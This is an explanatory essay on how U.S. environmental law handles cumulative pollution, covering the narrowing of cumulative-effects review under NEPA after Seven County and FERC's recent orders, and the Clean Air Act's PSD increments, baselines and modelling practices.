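NEPA does not mention cumulative effects. The duty to study them came from judges and the Council on Environmental Quality. Since 2025, the Supreme Court, the Council and two large federal agencies have narrowed that duty or questioned it.

The Supreme Court's main statement on the subject is in *Kleppe v. Sierra Club* (1976). The Sierra Club wanted the Department of the Interior to write a single EIS on coal development across the northern Great Plains. The Court refused to order one, because nobody had proposed a plan for the whole region. But it also said that when several proposals that will have a combined effect on a region are pending before an agency at the same time, the agency must consider their consequences together. Kranz and Perls quote this rule in *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County* (2025).

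The Council's 1978 regulations went much further. Their definition of cumulative impact required an agency to add a project's own impact to those of "other past, present, and reasonably foreseeable future actions", because serious harm could build up from actions that were "individually minor but collectively significant". The eleven firms at the lake applied one after another, so the rule in *Kleppe* might not have covered them, but the 1978 definition would have.

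The regulations also distinguished cumulative effects from direct and indirect ones. Suppose an agency is considering a railway into an oil field where deer spend the winter. The track takes up some of the deer's range, which is a direct effect. Oil companies then drill more wells because they can ship the oil by rail, and the range lost to those wells is an indirect effect. The cumulative effect is all the range the deer lose, including land under existing farms and under a highway that the state plans to build. Much of that loss would happen even without the railway, unlike the loss to the new wells.

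### The airport near Zion

The D.C. Circuit applied the 1978 definition strictly in a dispute over a small airport. St. George, Utah, had outgrown its airport, which had no room to expand, and wanted to build a replacement. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) studied how much noise the new airport would add in Zion National Park, about 25 miles away, and found the increase negligible. It approved the project in January 2001 based on an EA. The Grand Canyon Trust, a conservation group, sued, and Judge Rogers's opinion in *Grand Canyon Trust v. Federal Aviation Administration* (2002) sent the decision back to the FAA.

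The FAA had forecast the traffic at both sites. The daily figures below cover only flights on established instrument routes.

| Flights to and from St. George | Starting level | 2008 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per year, old airport | 46,193 | 59,640 | 78,490 |
| Per year, new airport | – | 63,290 | 79,220 |
| Per day over Zion, old airport | 31 | 48 | 67 |
| Per day over Zion, new airport | – | 54 | 69 |

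The FAA compared the new airport with the old one in the same year. By that measure, the new airport would add six flights a day over the park in 2008 and two in 2018. The FAA put the increase at about 2% of all such flights over or near the park. But St. George's flights over Zion would more than double by 2018 from their starting level of 31. The FAA expected most of the extra flights whether or not the city moved its airport, so it included almost all of that growth in its baseline and did not count it as an effect of the project.

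About 250 other flights a day passed over or near the park on the way to or from other airports. Aircraft directly overhead typically peaked at 45 to 65 decibels, while the park's background level was often in the low 20s. According to the Trust's expert evidence, 10 more decibels sound about twice as loud, so a jet could be 4 to 23 times as loud as the natural surroundings. On the loudest route, the FAA's own data suggested that aircraft noise would annoy 14% of visitors instead of 11%. Yet the FAA dealt with cumulative effects in a single sentence of its EA, claiming that "no known factors" could cause any.

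Rogers acknowledged that the FAA's work might be "a splendid incremental analysis", but the FAA had never added up the noise in the park, so nobody could tell whether another 2% would be significant there. The FAA had left out the 250 other flights, the sightseeing tours from St. George, and the planned growth of other airports in the region.

The FAA relied partly on the 1978 definition, which referred to an action's "incremental impact". Rogers pointed to the rest of the sentence, which tells an agency to add that increment to the impact of other actions. The FAA also read *Kleppe* as covering only projects that were "inextricably intertwined" with the airport. Rogers answered that *Kleppe* concerned the scope of an EIS and did not allow an agency to ignore total noise when deciding whether to write one. The FAA also could not rely on its comparison with the old airport, because comparing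 two futures shows only which is noisier, and both may be too noisy.

The opinion listed what an adequate analysis contains, following a 1985 appeals court ruling. The agency identifies the area the project will affect and the effects it expects there. It then identifies other past, present and foreseeable actions in the same area, estimates their effects, and works out the overall impact if all the effects accumulate. The choice of area can decide the result. In 1988 the D.C. Circuit had faulted an agency for studying whales and salmon only within one planning area, although the animals migrated through several areas that companies were developing at the same time.

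Rogers relied mainly on the regulations, whose authority neither side had questioned. But she also cited a 1972 ruling, issued before the regulations, in which the court warned that one more factory may be "the straw that breaks the back of the environmental camel". She thought that even without the regulatory definitions, it would be hard to see how an agency could rule out significant harm while ignoring existing noise. That argument matters more now that the definitions are no longer in force.

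One ruling does not show how often agencies lost on this ground, and this loss only delayed the project. The FAA approved the new airport in August 2006, according to the law firm Kaplan Kirsch's *FAA Issues Record of Decision Approving Construction of New St. George, Utah Airport*. The court had required the FAA to count the other flights, but NEPA did not let the court make the agency reduce them.

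### Effects an agency cannot prevent

Two years after the Zion ruling, the Supreme Court limited what agencies have to study in *Department of Transportation v. Public Citizen* (2004). The president had decided to let Mexican trucks operate more widely on American roads. A federal safety agency had to write rules for the trucks, but it had no power to keep out operators that complied. The Court ruled that the agency did not have to study the trucks' pollution. The law firm Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision* summarizes the principle that an agency need not analyse effects it has no authority to prevent. An EIS is supposed to inform a decision, and information about the pollution could not have changed the agency's decision.

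The principle is harder to apply when an agency can block a project but does not regulate the activities that the project makes possible, as in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). The Surface Transportation Board, which regulates railways, had approved an 88-mile line in Utah's Uinta Basin, where oil producers wanted to send their waxy crude to refineries on the Gulf Coast.

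The D.C. Circuit ruled in 2023 that the Board should have studied the effects of the extra drilling and refining. The court reasoned that the Board had the power to prevent those effects because it could refuse the railway if the environmental harm outweighed the transport benefits. The court also noted that nobody disputed the line's purpose, which was to expand oil production.

The Supreme Court reversed that decision in May 2025. All eight participating justices agreed on the result but split 5–3 on the reasons, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Supreme Court Narrows Scope of NEPA Review* (2025).

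Justice Kavanaugh, for the majority, started from NEPA's text, which refers to the "proposed action". The Board therefore had to study the construction and operation of the railway, but not oil wells and refineries. Those were separate projects that other people would start in other places, and the Board had no authority over them. The railway also could not have refused to carry the oil, because railways have to accept lawful freight.

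Under the majority's opinion, agencies may still have to study some distant effects. Kranz and Perls note that the EIS may have to cover a project's own run-off if it harms fish many miles down a river, or its emissions if they drift downwind. But agencies decide where to draw the line, and courts have to defer to them. Judges decide for themselves the legal question of whether an agency has authority over another project, but they defer to the agency on the factual question of whether that project is separate in time and place.

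Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justices Kagan and Jackson, would have decided the case on narrower grounds. In her view, an agency need not study a harm if the law that governs the agency does not allow it to reject or change a project because of that harm. She thought this settled the case, because the Board could not reject the railway over harm from the products it would carry. If an agency did have that authority, a court would then ask whether the agency had reasonably treated the harm as too remote. She criticized the majority for resting its analysis largely on policy.

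The wells and refineries were indirect effects, because the railway would cause more drilling and refining. The Court did not have to decide how an agency should treat existing harm from other projects in the affected area. If the Zion case arose today, the FAA could argue that the 250 flights from other airports are not effects of its decision. But it would still have to judge whether the noise from St. George was significant in a park that already has those flights. An agency can treat existing harm as part of a project's setting without treating it as an effect of the project.

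Kranz and Perls are less confident that courts will preserve this distinction. They think the majority's emphasis on the proposed project could mean that NEPA does not require cumulative analysis at all, and they doubt that courts will demand it where no regulation does. Before the ruling, the Council had withdrawn its regulations and told agencies to avoid the term "cumulative" in their new procedures.

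### Interior and FERC drop the separate category

The Department of the Interior rescinded more than 80% of its NEPA regulations in February 2026. The final rule removed the requirement to analyse direct, indirect and cumulative impacts, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *DOI Announces Major Rescission of NEPA Regulations*. The department still has to study "reasonably foreseeable" effects, because Congress wrote that phrase into NEPA in 2023.

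On 18 June 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which approves interstate gas pipelines and gas export terminals, issued an order allowing a company to expand its pipeline system in Pennsylvania and Ohio. The commissioners agreed with the substance of their staff's analysis of the project's cumulative effects. But they concluded that NEPA does not require a separate cumulative analysis, because the statute does not mention cumulative effects and the Council had rescinded the regulations that did.

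The commissioners also found that treating cumulative effects as a separate category had not helped agencies make informed decisions without undue procedural burdens. In their view, other activities near a pipeline still matter if they help FERC understand the pipeline's own effects. Anchondo and Farah (2026) reported in *FERC slashes cumulative NEPA environmental reviews* that FERC's chair said the commission was responding to the previous year's Supreme Court decision.

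Commissioner Judy Chang agreed with the approval but wrote separately. She quoted *Kleppe*'s statement that cumulative impacts are "what require a comprehensive impact statement". She noted that courts and litigants had cited the opinion for fifty years for the idea that agencies must judge a project's effects in the context of its environment. She intended to keep considering the overall condition of a project's surroundings.

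Her position may differ little from the majority's in practice. The National Law Review interprets the order as dropping cumulative effects only as a separate category, and notes that FERC's regulations still require applicants to identify them. It is less clear which nearby activities FERC will now consider relevant.

An agency is most likely to overlook projects that have not been built yet. Air monitors measure pollution from all existing sources, so an accurate description of present conditions already includes much of the effect of past projects. But monitors cannot measure pollution from a terminal that has a permit but has not been built. At the lake, a reading of 60 does not include pollution from ten factories that the regulator has approved and that are still under construction. The 1978 definition required an agency to add these factories, but an agency that only describes the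 surroundings may omit them.

In October 2026 FERC proposed to cut its analysis further. Applicants for export terminals and compressor stations, which keep gas moving through pipelines, usually submit computer models of how their emissions will combine with existing pollution and emissions from nearby sources. Legal 500's *FERC Proposes Streamlined Environmental Review For Natural Gas Projects* (2026) explains that under the draft policy, FERC would no longer ordinarily require this modelling. It would still consider a project's emissions, the existing air quality and any mitigation, but it would generally accept compliance with the Clean Air Act as enough to show that the emissions were not significant.

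Over Chang's dissent, FERC reasoned that the models caused delay and duplicated work by the EPA and state agencies. Mondaq's *FERC Hits The Gas* adds that FERC contrasted itself with the environmental regulators, which use such models to make substantive decisions about emissions.

### The CP2 terminal

Two D.C. Circuit rulings on gas projects, two years apart, illustrate how much judicial review has relaxed. In *Healthy Gulf v. FERC* (2024), the court considered a project whose nitrogen dioxide emissions were below the significant impact level, the concentration below which the EPA treats a single source's effect as insignificant. FERC had concluded from this that the project's cumulative effects were insignificant too. The court called this a "non sequitur". On FERC's reasoning, a project could have significant cumulative effects only if it was already significant by itself, which would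 make a separate cumulative analysis pointless.

FERC was then reviewing CP2, Venture Global's proposal for a liquefied natural gas export terminal in Cameron Parish, Louisiana, with an 85-mile pipeline. Because of *Healthy Gulf*, FERC set aside part of its air analysis in November 2024 and ordered a supplementary study. Environmental groups and local residents challenged FERC's eventual approval. Judge Ginsburg (2026) rejected all their claims on 25 August in *For a Better Bayou v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission*.

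The first study had predicted that pollution around the terminal would exceed the one-hour standard for nitrogen dioxide. The supplementary study, in May 2025, predicted no breach of any air standard. FERC attributed the difference largely to an updated list of pollution sources from Louisiana's environmental agency.

That list no longer included Magnolia, another planned gas terminal on the same ship channel. Magnolia's air permits had expired, but its FERC approval was still valid. The challengers warned that if Magnolia got new permits, FERC would have no further chance to consider the two terminals together. Ginsburg replied that agencies should focus on "the project at hand" and that Magnolia's return was speculative. But if Magnolia returns, FERC will have approved both terminals without including Magnolia in the final analysis of CP2.

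FERC also counted the ships that would serve CP2 and one neighbouring Venture Global terminal, but it left out those serving six other terminals. FERC explained that modelling a ship's emissions required many assumptions and that its data on the other terminals were several years old, and the court accepted this. An uncertain estimate may mislead, but leaving the ships out treats their emissions as zero, which is too low if any of those terminals is operating.

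The pipeline's compressor station raised the issue from *Healthy Gulf* again. FERC ended its analysis because the station's emissions were below the significant impact levels. It argued that *Healthy Gulf* restricted only a later step in its method. Ginsburg disagreed but found that FERC had now justified stopping early. FERC had cited the distance to other sources, the permits that limited those sources, monitors that showed acceptable air nearby, and the station's small contribution. *Healthy Gulf* therefore still requires an agency to explain why a small addition is unimportant in its setting, but the explanation can be brief.

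The court reviewed CP2 under the cumulative effects regulation that applied during FERC's proceedings, so it did not decide whether NEPA alone requires a cumulative effects analysis. The ruling shows how much an agency may omit even when it has a clear duty to consider other projects. At the March hearing, Judge Patricia Millett told the challengers' lawyer that FERC was doing the review they wanted, but "they just didn't reach the conclusion that you want", according to E&E News's *DC Circuit leans toward FERC in fight over Louisiana gas terminal*.

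The same court has deferred to agencies in other cases since *Seven County*. In August 2025 it rejected a challenge to FERC's approval of the Saguaro pipeline to Mexico, which Maize describes in *Citing Seven County, DC court upholds FERC on gas pipeline challenge*. In another gas case that year, its judges said that "the era of searching NEPA review is over". One of them, Judge Karen Henderson, has argued that much of the court's older NEPA case law is no longer valid because it lacks a basis in the statute's text. If her colleagues agree, the parts of the Zion ruling that rest on the repealed regulations will be especially vulnerable.

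### For and against the narrowing

Supporters of the narrowing emphasize delay. Venture Global applied for CP2 in December 2021, and FERC denied the last request for a rehearing in August 2025, after two impact statements, the first more than 600 pages long. The lawsuit lasted another year. In *Seven County*, Kavanaugh complained that opponents had turned NEPA into "a blunt and haphazard tool" for stopping or slowing construction (quoted in Bloomberg Law). An essay from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that some lower courts turned a purely procedural duty into a way to defeat major projects.

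Cumulative analysis is prone to such disputes because an agency could always have included another project. The agency may know little about other companies' plans, and those plans may change before it finishes its study.

The evidence on delay is less clear than the complaints suggest. Kranz and Perls cite research finding that NEPA rarely delayed projects significantly, and that when it did, the cause was often a shortage of agency staff and resources combined with inconsistent, overlapping standards. That research covers NEPA reviews in general, so it cannot show how much time agencies will save by dropping cumulative analysis. In the CP2 case, FERC had allowed limited construction to start after its first approval in 2024, and the court twice refused to halt the work. The lawsuit made more work for the company and FERC, but it did not stop construction.

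Supporters also argue that agencies should not study problems they cannot solve. In *Seven County*, both the majority and the concurrence expected other agencies to handle the drilling and refining. Kranz and Perls object that the majority offered no evidence for this, and that Congress and the agencies may exempt more projects from review. Most federal environmental laws regulate one source and one pollutant at a time. A family living near a refinery, a port and a highway may breathe pollution from all three, while no agency has clear authority to address the total.

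The argument from limited powers is much stronger for indirect effects than for cumulative ones. The Surface Transportation Board cannot regulate a refinery in Texas, and studying the refinery would not change that. But a regulator with no control over ten existing factories on a lake can still refuse the eleventh or make it install a filter. To choose sensibly, it needs to know how polluted the lake already is.

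Kranz and Perls point out that agencies may still study more than the minimum. *Seven County* therefore gives them more discretion to study either more or less, and a future administration could restore detailed cumulative analysis without a new law. A company planning a project over ten years, or a town that may have to live beside it, can't rely on either approach lasting.

Even at its strongest, the duty to count other projects only required agencies to disclose those projects' effects. NEPA "imposes no substantive environmental obligations or restrictions", as Ginsburg quotes from *Seven County*. Disclosure can still affect the outcome, because it gives opponents evidence and may embarrass an agency into asking for changes. But those effects depend on who reads the report and how much influence they have.

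NEPA also sets no numerical threshold for judging total effects. In the CP2 case, FERC compared the combined pollution with the EPA's ambient standards. The challengers argued that air within those standards could still cause asthma and early deaths, but the court accepted the standards as a reasonable benchmark. The standards come from the Clean Air Act, which, unlike NEPA, limits the total by requiring anyone who wants to build a major source of pollution to show that it will not cause or contribute to a violation of them.

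## How does the Clean Air Act cap added pollution in clean areas, and has the cap held?

Ambient standards alone do little to keep clean air clean. If a valley's air contains a third of the nitrogen dioxide that the standard allows, companies could keep building factories there until the air barely met the standard, and no single factory would have broken it. In the early 1970s the EPA did nothing to prevent this. The Sierra Club sued, and in *Sierra Club v. Ruckelshaus* (1972) a federal trial court in Washington ruled that the agency had to prevent significant deterioration of air that was cleaner than the standards required. The judge relied on the Clean Air Act's stated purpose, to "protect and enhance" the nation's air.

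An appeals court affirmed the ruling without an opinion, and in 1973 an evenly split Supreme Court left it in force, also without giving reasons. The EPA then had to design a programme that the Act did not describe. It issued the first rules in December 1974, and Congress wrote a modified version into the Act in 1977.

The Prevention of Significant Deterioration (PSD) programme covers any new plant that could emit at least 250 tons of a regulated pollutant a year, or 100 tons if the plant belongs to one of 28 listed types, according to *A Primer on New Source Review and Strategies for Success* (von Oppenfeld, Hiser and Freeze, 2002). It also covers large expansions of existing plants. To get the permit required before building, the owner must use the best available control technology and show that the emissions will not cause or contribute to a breach of an ambient standard or of a second,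 local limit on added pollution.

### Increments and ceilings

Unlike NEPA, the Clean Air Act uses numbers to define what counts as significant. An increment is the total rise in a pollutant's concentration allowed above the baseline in an area with clean air. The ceiling is the baseline plus the increment, and it can never be higher than the ambient standard. The EPA's *Prevention of Significant Deterioration New Source Review* (2007) explains that once growth has used up the increment, regulators cannot issue more PSD permits until someone reduces emissions.

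The size of the increment depends on the area's class. Class I has the smallest increments and includes 158 national parks, wilderness areas and similar places that Congress listed in the Act. Almost everywhere else with clean air is in Class II. A state or tribe can move an area into Class III to allow more industry. By 2007 none had done so, though some tribes had moved land from Class II to Class I.

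Congress set the first increments, for sulphur dioxide and particulates. The EPA added increments for nitrogen dioxide in 1988 and for fine particles (at most 2.5 microns wide) in 2010. The values below are in micrograms per cubic metre of air (µg/m³).

| Pollutant | Averaging period | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particles up to 10 microns | Year | 4 | 17 | 34 |
| | 24 hours | 8 | 30 | 60 |
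| Fine particles | Year | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| | 24 hours | 2 | 9 | 18 |
| Sulphur dioxide | Year | 2 | 20 | 40 |
| | 24 hours | 5 | 91 | 182 |
| | 3 hours | 25 | 512 | 700 |
| Nitrogen dioxide | Year | 2.5 | 25 | 50 |

For example, a Class II area might have a baseline annual nitrogen dioxide concentration of 30 µg/m³. The increment is 25 µg/m³, so the ceiling is 55. Four companies apply for permits one after another, and for simplicity, all their emissions reach the same spot.

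| Step | Addition | Concentration | Room left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | – | 30 | 25 |
| First source | 10 | 40 | 15 |
| Second source | 9 | 49 | 6 |
| Third source | 4 | 53 | 2 |
| Fourth source applies | 5 | 58 if built | Permit refused |

Even with the fourth source, annual nitrogen dioxide would be far below the national ambient standard of 100 µg/m³. The fourth source is also smaller than the first two, but the earlier sources have left too little of the allowed increase for it. If the first source later installs better equipment and adds only 7 µg/m³, the concentration falls to 50 µg/m³ and the fourth source fits exactly within the cap. A rise of 25.1 µg/m³ would still exceed the cap, because the EPA does not round.

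If the baseline had been 85, the ceiling would have been 100 instead of 110, and only 15 of the 25 would have been usable.

The limits have exceptions. For periods shorter than a year, a violation occurs only if the second-highest reading exceeds the increment. In Class I areas, a company whose emissions would exceed the increment can seek a variance from the federal official responsible for the park. If the official agrees that the emissions will not harm visibility or the park's other air-related qualities, the company may get a permit under higher limits, generally equal to those for Class II. The official can also persuade the state to refuse a project that stays within the increment but would harm the park. The increment in Class I areas is therefore a presumption, which evidence about actual harm can overturn in either direction.

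### When the counting starts

The baseline date for most emissions is the date of the first complete PSD application in the area. Growth in traffic, housing and small factories raises the baseline before that date and uses up the increment after it. Suppose traffic in the example area adds 1 µg/m³ a year for ten years before any large company applies. The baseline is then 40 and the ceiling is 65, although nobody decided to allow the extra 10.

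Construction at large plants counts against the increment from 6 January 1975 for sulphur dioxide and the original particulate increments, and from 8 February 1988 for nitrogen dioxide. The resulting emissions use increment even if they begin before the area's first PSD application, though regulators do not calculate how much they use until that application arrives.

In 1978 the EPA tried to start counting added pollution everywhere from 7 August 1977. Its lawyer argued that if companies built five small plants in each of two clean areas at the same time, it made no sense to count the plants in only one area because of when a large company first applied for a permit. In *Alabama Power v. Costle* (1979) the D.C. Circuit rejected the single date. The court found that Congress had understood that areas would be treated differently and had a practical reason to accept this, because the first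 applicant was supposed to monitor the air and supply the baseline data.

The area's boundaries matter as much as the date. Stensvaag (2005), in the first part of *Preventing Significant Deterioration Under the Clean Air Act*, gives Tennessee as an example. If the whole state is one baseline area, the first application starts the count statewide. If each of its 95 counties is a separate area, an application in one county may not start it in the other 94. Developers therefore tend to prefer small areas and late dates, while environmental groups prefer the opposite.

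States can also redraw the areas afterwards, and this was common by the time the second part of the study, Stensvaag's *Preventing Significant Deterioration Under the Clean Air Act* (2006), appeared. In one of its hypothetical cases, a plant in one Tennessee county sets a statewide date of 1995. When the state later splits its territory, two other counties get a date of 1999, the year a second plant applied. Four years of growth in those counties then count toward the baseline instead of the increment. Someone in 2004 must also determine how clean the air was in 1999, which Stensvaag expected to require "a considerable amount of fudging".

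### Who uses the increment

After the baseline date, almost any increase in emissions counts against the increment, including those from cars, wood stoves and surface coal mines. A state governor can ask to exclude a few kinds, such as temporary construction dust and emissions from new sources outside the United States. Extra emissions also count if a state relaxes the limits on an existing plant, as do emissions from a plant built illegally. Louisiana-Pacific, a wood products company, paid a penalty of $11.1 million for building 14 large plants in 11 states without PSD permits.

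But only large plants have to pass the increment test before they can build. Alaska's permit programme for small sources did not include this test. When the EPA approved the programme in 1991, the agency acknowledged that the state might permit a small source that would violate an increment. The state would then have to correct the violation by changing its general plan for clean air. Small sources can therefore use up the increment first, and a large applicant may discover this only when it compiles its own list of emissions in the area.

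The Act does not specify how to divide an increment among applicants. In 1978 the EPA generally chose "first-come, first-served," but it admitted that this might not be adequate in the long run and said that states should consider other methods. Stensvaag found that the default had persisted almost everywhere. As at the lake, this default can shut out a more valuable project that applies later.

States can reserve room for later projects. New York had a policy that no single project should use more than 25% of the available annual increment, or 75% of the short-term one, without special clearance. In the nitrogen dioxide example, a 25% limit would have held the first source to 6.25 µg/m³ instead of 10. Other regulators let one plant use most of an increment. In 1981 the EPA approved a change in a state's limits that was expected to raise daily sulphur dioxide levels by 87.3 of the 91 µg/m³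 allowed. In 2001 it approved another that would let a fibreglass plant use 23.5 of the 30 µg/m³ allowed for daily particulates.

Pollution also crosses state borders. If two states disagree over a shared increment, EPA policy has been to limit each state's sources to half of it at the state line.

Emission cuts made after the baseline date make room for new projects under the cap. These cuts can happen when a plant closes or installs better equipment, or when an applicant persuades an existing plant to emit less. When the EPA set the nitrogen dioxide increments in 1988, it expected cleaner cars to make room for industry for at least five to ten years.

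The EPA also gives credit for some reductions that large plants made before the baseline date, and Stensvaag finds this much harder to justify. Suppose a company closes an old boiler that had been adding 5 µg/m³, and the area's baseline, which already reflects the closure, is then 30. If the EPA also gives the area a credit of 5, pollution can rise to 60 instead of 55. The EPA reasoned that companies would otherwise keep old equipment running until after the baseline date to earn credit for closing it. That concern is sensible, but the credit allows more pollution now because the air used to be dirtier.

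### Baselines that nobody measured

Stensvaag found that for almost 30 years the EPA had avoided every step of the simple check on whether the cap has held, which is to measure the air on the baseline date, add the increment, write down the ceiling and keep measuring. Regulators rarely measured baselines. He found no written ceilings apart from the ambient standards themselves, and regulators used only computer models to judge compliance with the increments.

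The models track changes in emissions. A company lists the sources near its site whose emissions have changed since the baseline date, estimates the size of each change, and uses a model of wind and terrain to predict how much these changes have raised ground-level concentrations. In one of Stensvaag's examples, three groups of sources emit an extra 15, 60 and 25 tons of particulates a year, which the model converts into rises of 2, 7 and 3 µg/m³. The total is 12 µg/m³, which leaves 5 of the 17 µg/m³ increment. The calculation doesn't depend on how polluted the air was at the baseline date, and the EPA wrote in its 1990 draft manual that "no determination of the baseline concentration needs to be made".

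The statute appears to require otherwise, since it defines the baseline by available air quality data and by monitoring that the applicant must submit, normally covering a full year. In *Alabama Power*, the EPA argued that monitoring was infeasible for most pollutants. The court answered that Congress wanted monitoring to "impose a certain discipline on the use of modeling techniques".

The EPA restored the monitoring requirement in 1980 but allowed broad exemptions. A regulator may waive monitoring for nitrogen dioxide if the project would add less than 14 µg/m³ to the annual average, or if the existing concentration is below that level. In a Class II area, a single project could use more than half of the increment without anyone measuring the air first. Applicants may also use a model, rather than measurements, to show that the existing air is clean enough for a waiver. The agency set the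 threshold at five times the lowest concentration that instruments could detect, not by judging how much of an increment was unimportant.

Stensvaag worked from the statute, the regulations, thousands of federal notices and the published rulings, and he warned that conclusions from such material were "highly impressionistic". A full account would require tens of thousands of documents from hundreds of permits, scattered through state offices and often filed with unrelated papers. This limits what he could say about individual permits, and a state may have kept careful measurements that never appeared in a federal notice. His main finding is better supported because the EPA confirmed it, writing in its 2007 notice that regulators had not used monitoring to establish baselines or to evaluate how much increment was left.

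### Why the EPA preferred models

The EPA had good reasons for some of this. A monitor cannot measure pollution from a plant that does not exist yet, so every decision on a new permit needs a model. Stensvaag fully accepts this, but he notes that regulators also use models to plan how an area will meet the ambient standards, then measure the air to check whether the plan worked. They could do the same with increments.

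The agency's better argument is that monitoring data don't show which pollution counts against the increment. Suppose particulates rise from 20 to 30 µg/m³ in an area with an increment of 17. If 6 of the 10 added came from sources that the law excludes, only 4 count and 13 remain, though the monitor readings alone would suggest that 7 remain. Stensvaag concedes that monitoring data alone would give the wrong answer here. He proposes recalculating the baseline openly whenever the law requires an adjustment, and publishing the new ceiling.

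Clean areas also had few monitors, and the EPA observed in 1974 that readings there varied widely at random. The legal scholar Craig Oren, in a 1988 article on the programme that Stensvaag quotes, added that concentrations change with the weather and with how hard each plant is running. A regulator who relied on measurements would have to choose which day or year to count. Regulators face the same difficulty with the ambient standards, but they have worked out rules for it.

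Companies objected on the more practical grounds that a year of monitoring costs money and can delay an application. The EPA agreed that the data were often unnecessary. In 1996 it proposed letting regulators waive the requirement whenever they saw no use for the results, but it apparently never adopted the proposal.

Modelling has its own difficulties, which grow with each new plant. John Quarles, a former acting head of the EPA, predicted in 1979 that the bookkeeping might become overwhelming. Each plant raises pollution by a different amount at every point around it, so the next applicant has to find out how much earlier plants contribute everywhere its own emissions will reach. If three plants stand in a triangle, their plumes may never meet on the same day, yet all three may raise the annual average at the same spot. Quarles concluded that regulators would judge an increment by "a set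 of books", without using current air measurements.

### Permitted and actual emissions

Regulators can keep accurate records and still allow too much pollution, depending on which emissions they count. A permit sets the most that a plant may emit, but many plants emit less. In 1980, the EPA decided to count actual emissions where it had evidence of them, usually averaged over the previous two years. It feared that regulators would otherwise refuse new plants because of pollution that was permitted but never emitted.

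The agency gave the example of a plant with a permit for 600 tons of sulphur dioxide a year that had emitted only about 300 because demand for its product was weak. A second company applying for a permit nearby could count the first plant's emissions as 300 tons. Stensvaag points out that nothing in the rules reduced the first plant's permit to match. If demand recovered, the plant could lawfully go back to 600 tons.

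This would change the outcome for the fourth source in the nitrogen dioxide example. Suppose the first source has a permit to add 10 µg/m³ but adds only 6 because business is slow. The recorded increases are then 6, 9 and 4, a total of 19, which leaves room for the fourth source's 5. When the first source returns to full production, the four together add 28. This raises the concentration to 58, above the ceiling of 55, even though every company is complying with its permit.

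In an Indiana case, the result depended on a small difference between permitted and actual emissions. A plant's permit allowed it to emit 1.2 pounds of sulphur dioxide per million British thermal units of heat. Modelling at that limit predicted that daily sulphur dioxide would rise by 98 µg/m³, above the increment of 91. The EPA noted that the plant's emission rate had never exceeded 1.1 pounds over two years and, using that figure, found the increment protected. This fairly described the air at the time, but gave no assurance that the plant's emissions would stay that low.

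Applicants can also change the model. Regulators usually start with a simple one that deliberately overestimates pollution, then move to a more detailed one if the first predicts a violation. This saves effort, and the detailed model is often more accurate. But in 1984 the EPA went further and advised using whatever level of modelling sophistication was needed to show that sources would not violate the increments. An applicant that passes with a crude model has no reason to try a better one, so the method tends to correct overestimates but not underestimates.

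Wyoming changed the definition of the air to which the limits applied. Six surface coal mines in the Powder River Basin each had a 30-year plan covering between 7.9 and 22 square miles. The state wanted to exempt the air over all this land, including parts not yet mined, from both the increments and the ambient standards for particulates. The EPA first concluded that violations of the increments would follow, and state officials acknowledged the concern. The EPA eventually approved the change on condition that the state and the companies carried out monitoring and modelling. In 1990, Congress effectively removed those conditions and told the EPA to correct models that overestimated dust from such mines.

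### Has the cap stopped anyone?

The evidence on refused or redesigned permits is mostly expert remarks. Alan Loeb and Tiffany Elliott wrote in 1994 that the increment test was "merely a routine analytical exercise" for applicants. Stensvaag thought the federal notices supported the view that this was true in the vast majority of cases, though he called them a weak source for judging how often models predicted violations. Neither study counts the refusals.

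Oren reported in 1988 that the increments caused trouble most often when a single plant would use up the daily increment for sulphur dioxide. This usually happened in a valley, where the wind blew the plant's emissions straight into a hillside. Moving the plant to level ground nearby might solve the problem. If Oren was right, the increments had mainly affected where and how companies built large plants. They had rarely stopped a modest project because earlier ones had used up the increment, which is what happens in the nitrogen dioxide example.

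A low number of refusals could mean that the cap led companies to change their projects before applying, or that regulators adjusted the accounting until every project fitted. After hiring a modeller, a company may choose a better filter or another site, which leaves no record of a refusal. The EPA has argued that increments encourage tighter controls for this reason. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher would need early designs as well as final permits, or reliable air measurements.

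National averages are only weak evidence that the cap has held. EPA monitoring shows that concentrations of sulphur dioxide and nitrogen dioxide have fallen far since 1990, so many clean areas are probably cleaner now than on their baseline dates. But rules for cars, fuels and existing power stations also reduced this pollution, and a national average can fall while the air in one valley gets worse. Without a written baseline for that valley, residents cannot easily find out whether its pollution has stayed below the ceiling.

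### The dispute over nitrogen

Courts have also considered whether the increments are the right size. Congress set the first ones and told the EPA to write rules for nitrogen oxides by August 1979, but the agency didn't finish until October 1988. It copied the proportions Congress had used for the other pollutants, so the increments for nitrogen dioxide are 2.5% of the ambient standard in Class I, 25% in Class II and 50% in Class III.

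The Environmental Defense Fund sued, and in 1990 the D.C. Circuit sent the rules back. The court accepted that these percentages were a reasonable minimum, but the EPA had never considered whether the programme's other goals, such as protecting parks, required something stricter. An ambient standard covers all harms to health and welfare, whereas the PSD programme gives special weight to wild and scenic places. The judges reasoned that a pollutant that affects people mildly but wilderness severely might need a much lower increment than its ambient standard would suggest.

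The 1988 rules stayed in force during the 15 years the EPA took to reconsider them. In October 2005 the agency kept all three increments unchanged. It reasoned that it had to judge the increments together with the rest of the programme, including the requirement for the best available technology, the special review for parks, and a separate study of effects on visibility, soils and vegetation. It also allowed states to propose alternatives to the nitrogen dioxide increments.

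Environmental Defense, as the group was then called, sued again and lost. In the D.C. Circuit's *Environmental Defense v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2007), Judge Henderson wrote that the agency had "scrupulously followed" the court's earlier instructions. The judges deferred to the EPA's reading of an ambiguous statute and did not decide whether 25 µg/m³ was the right number.

The ruling therefore leaves the increments only loosely connected to actual harm. A Class II area that starts at 10 µg/m³ of nitrogen dioxide may rise to 35, and one that starts at 70 may rise to 95. The law treats these increases as equal, although the second leaves people breathing much dirtier air and the first might do more damage to a sensitive forest. Stensvaag takes fixed additions to different baselines as given, but he credits Oren with criticizing the approach thoroughly.

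### Repeal or repair

People have complained about the programme's complexity since it began. At a Senate hearing in 1981, Senator Pete Domenici of New Mexico said he could not believe that preserving clean air required anything so complicated. Another argument for repealing the increments is that they duplicate other requirements. Without them, large new plants would still have to use the best available technology and comply with the ambient standards. If the increment test is usually a formality, it may add little beyond consultants' reports.

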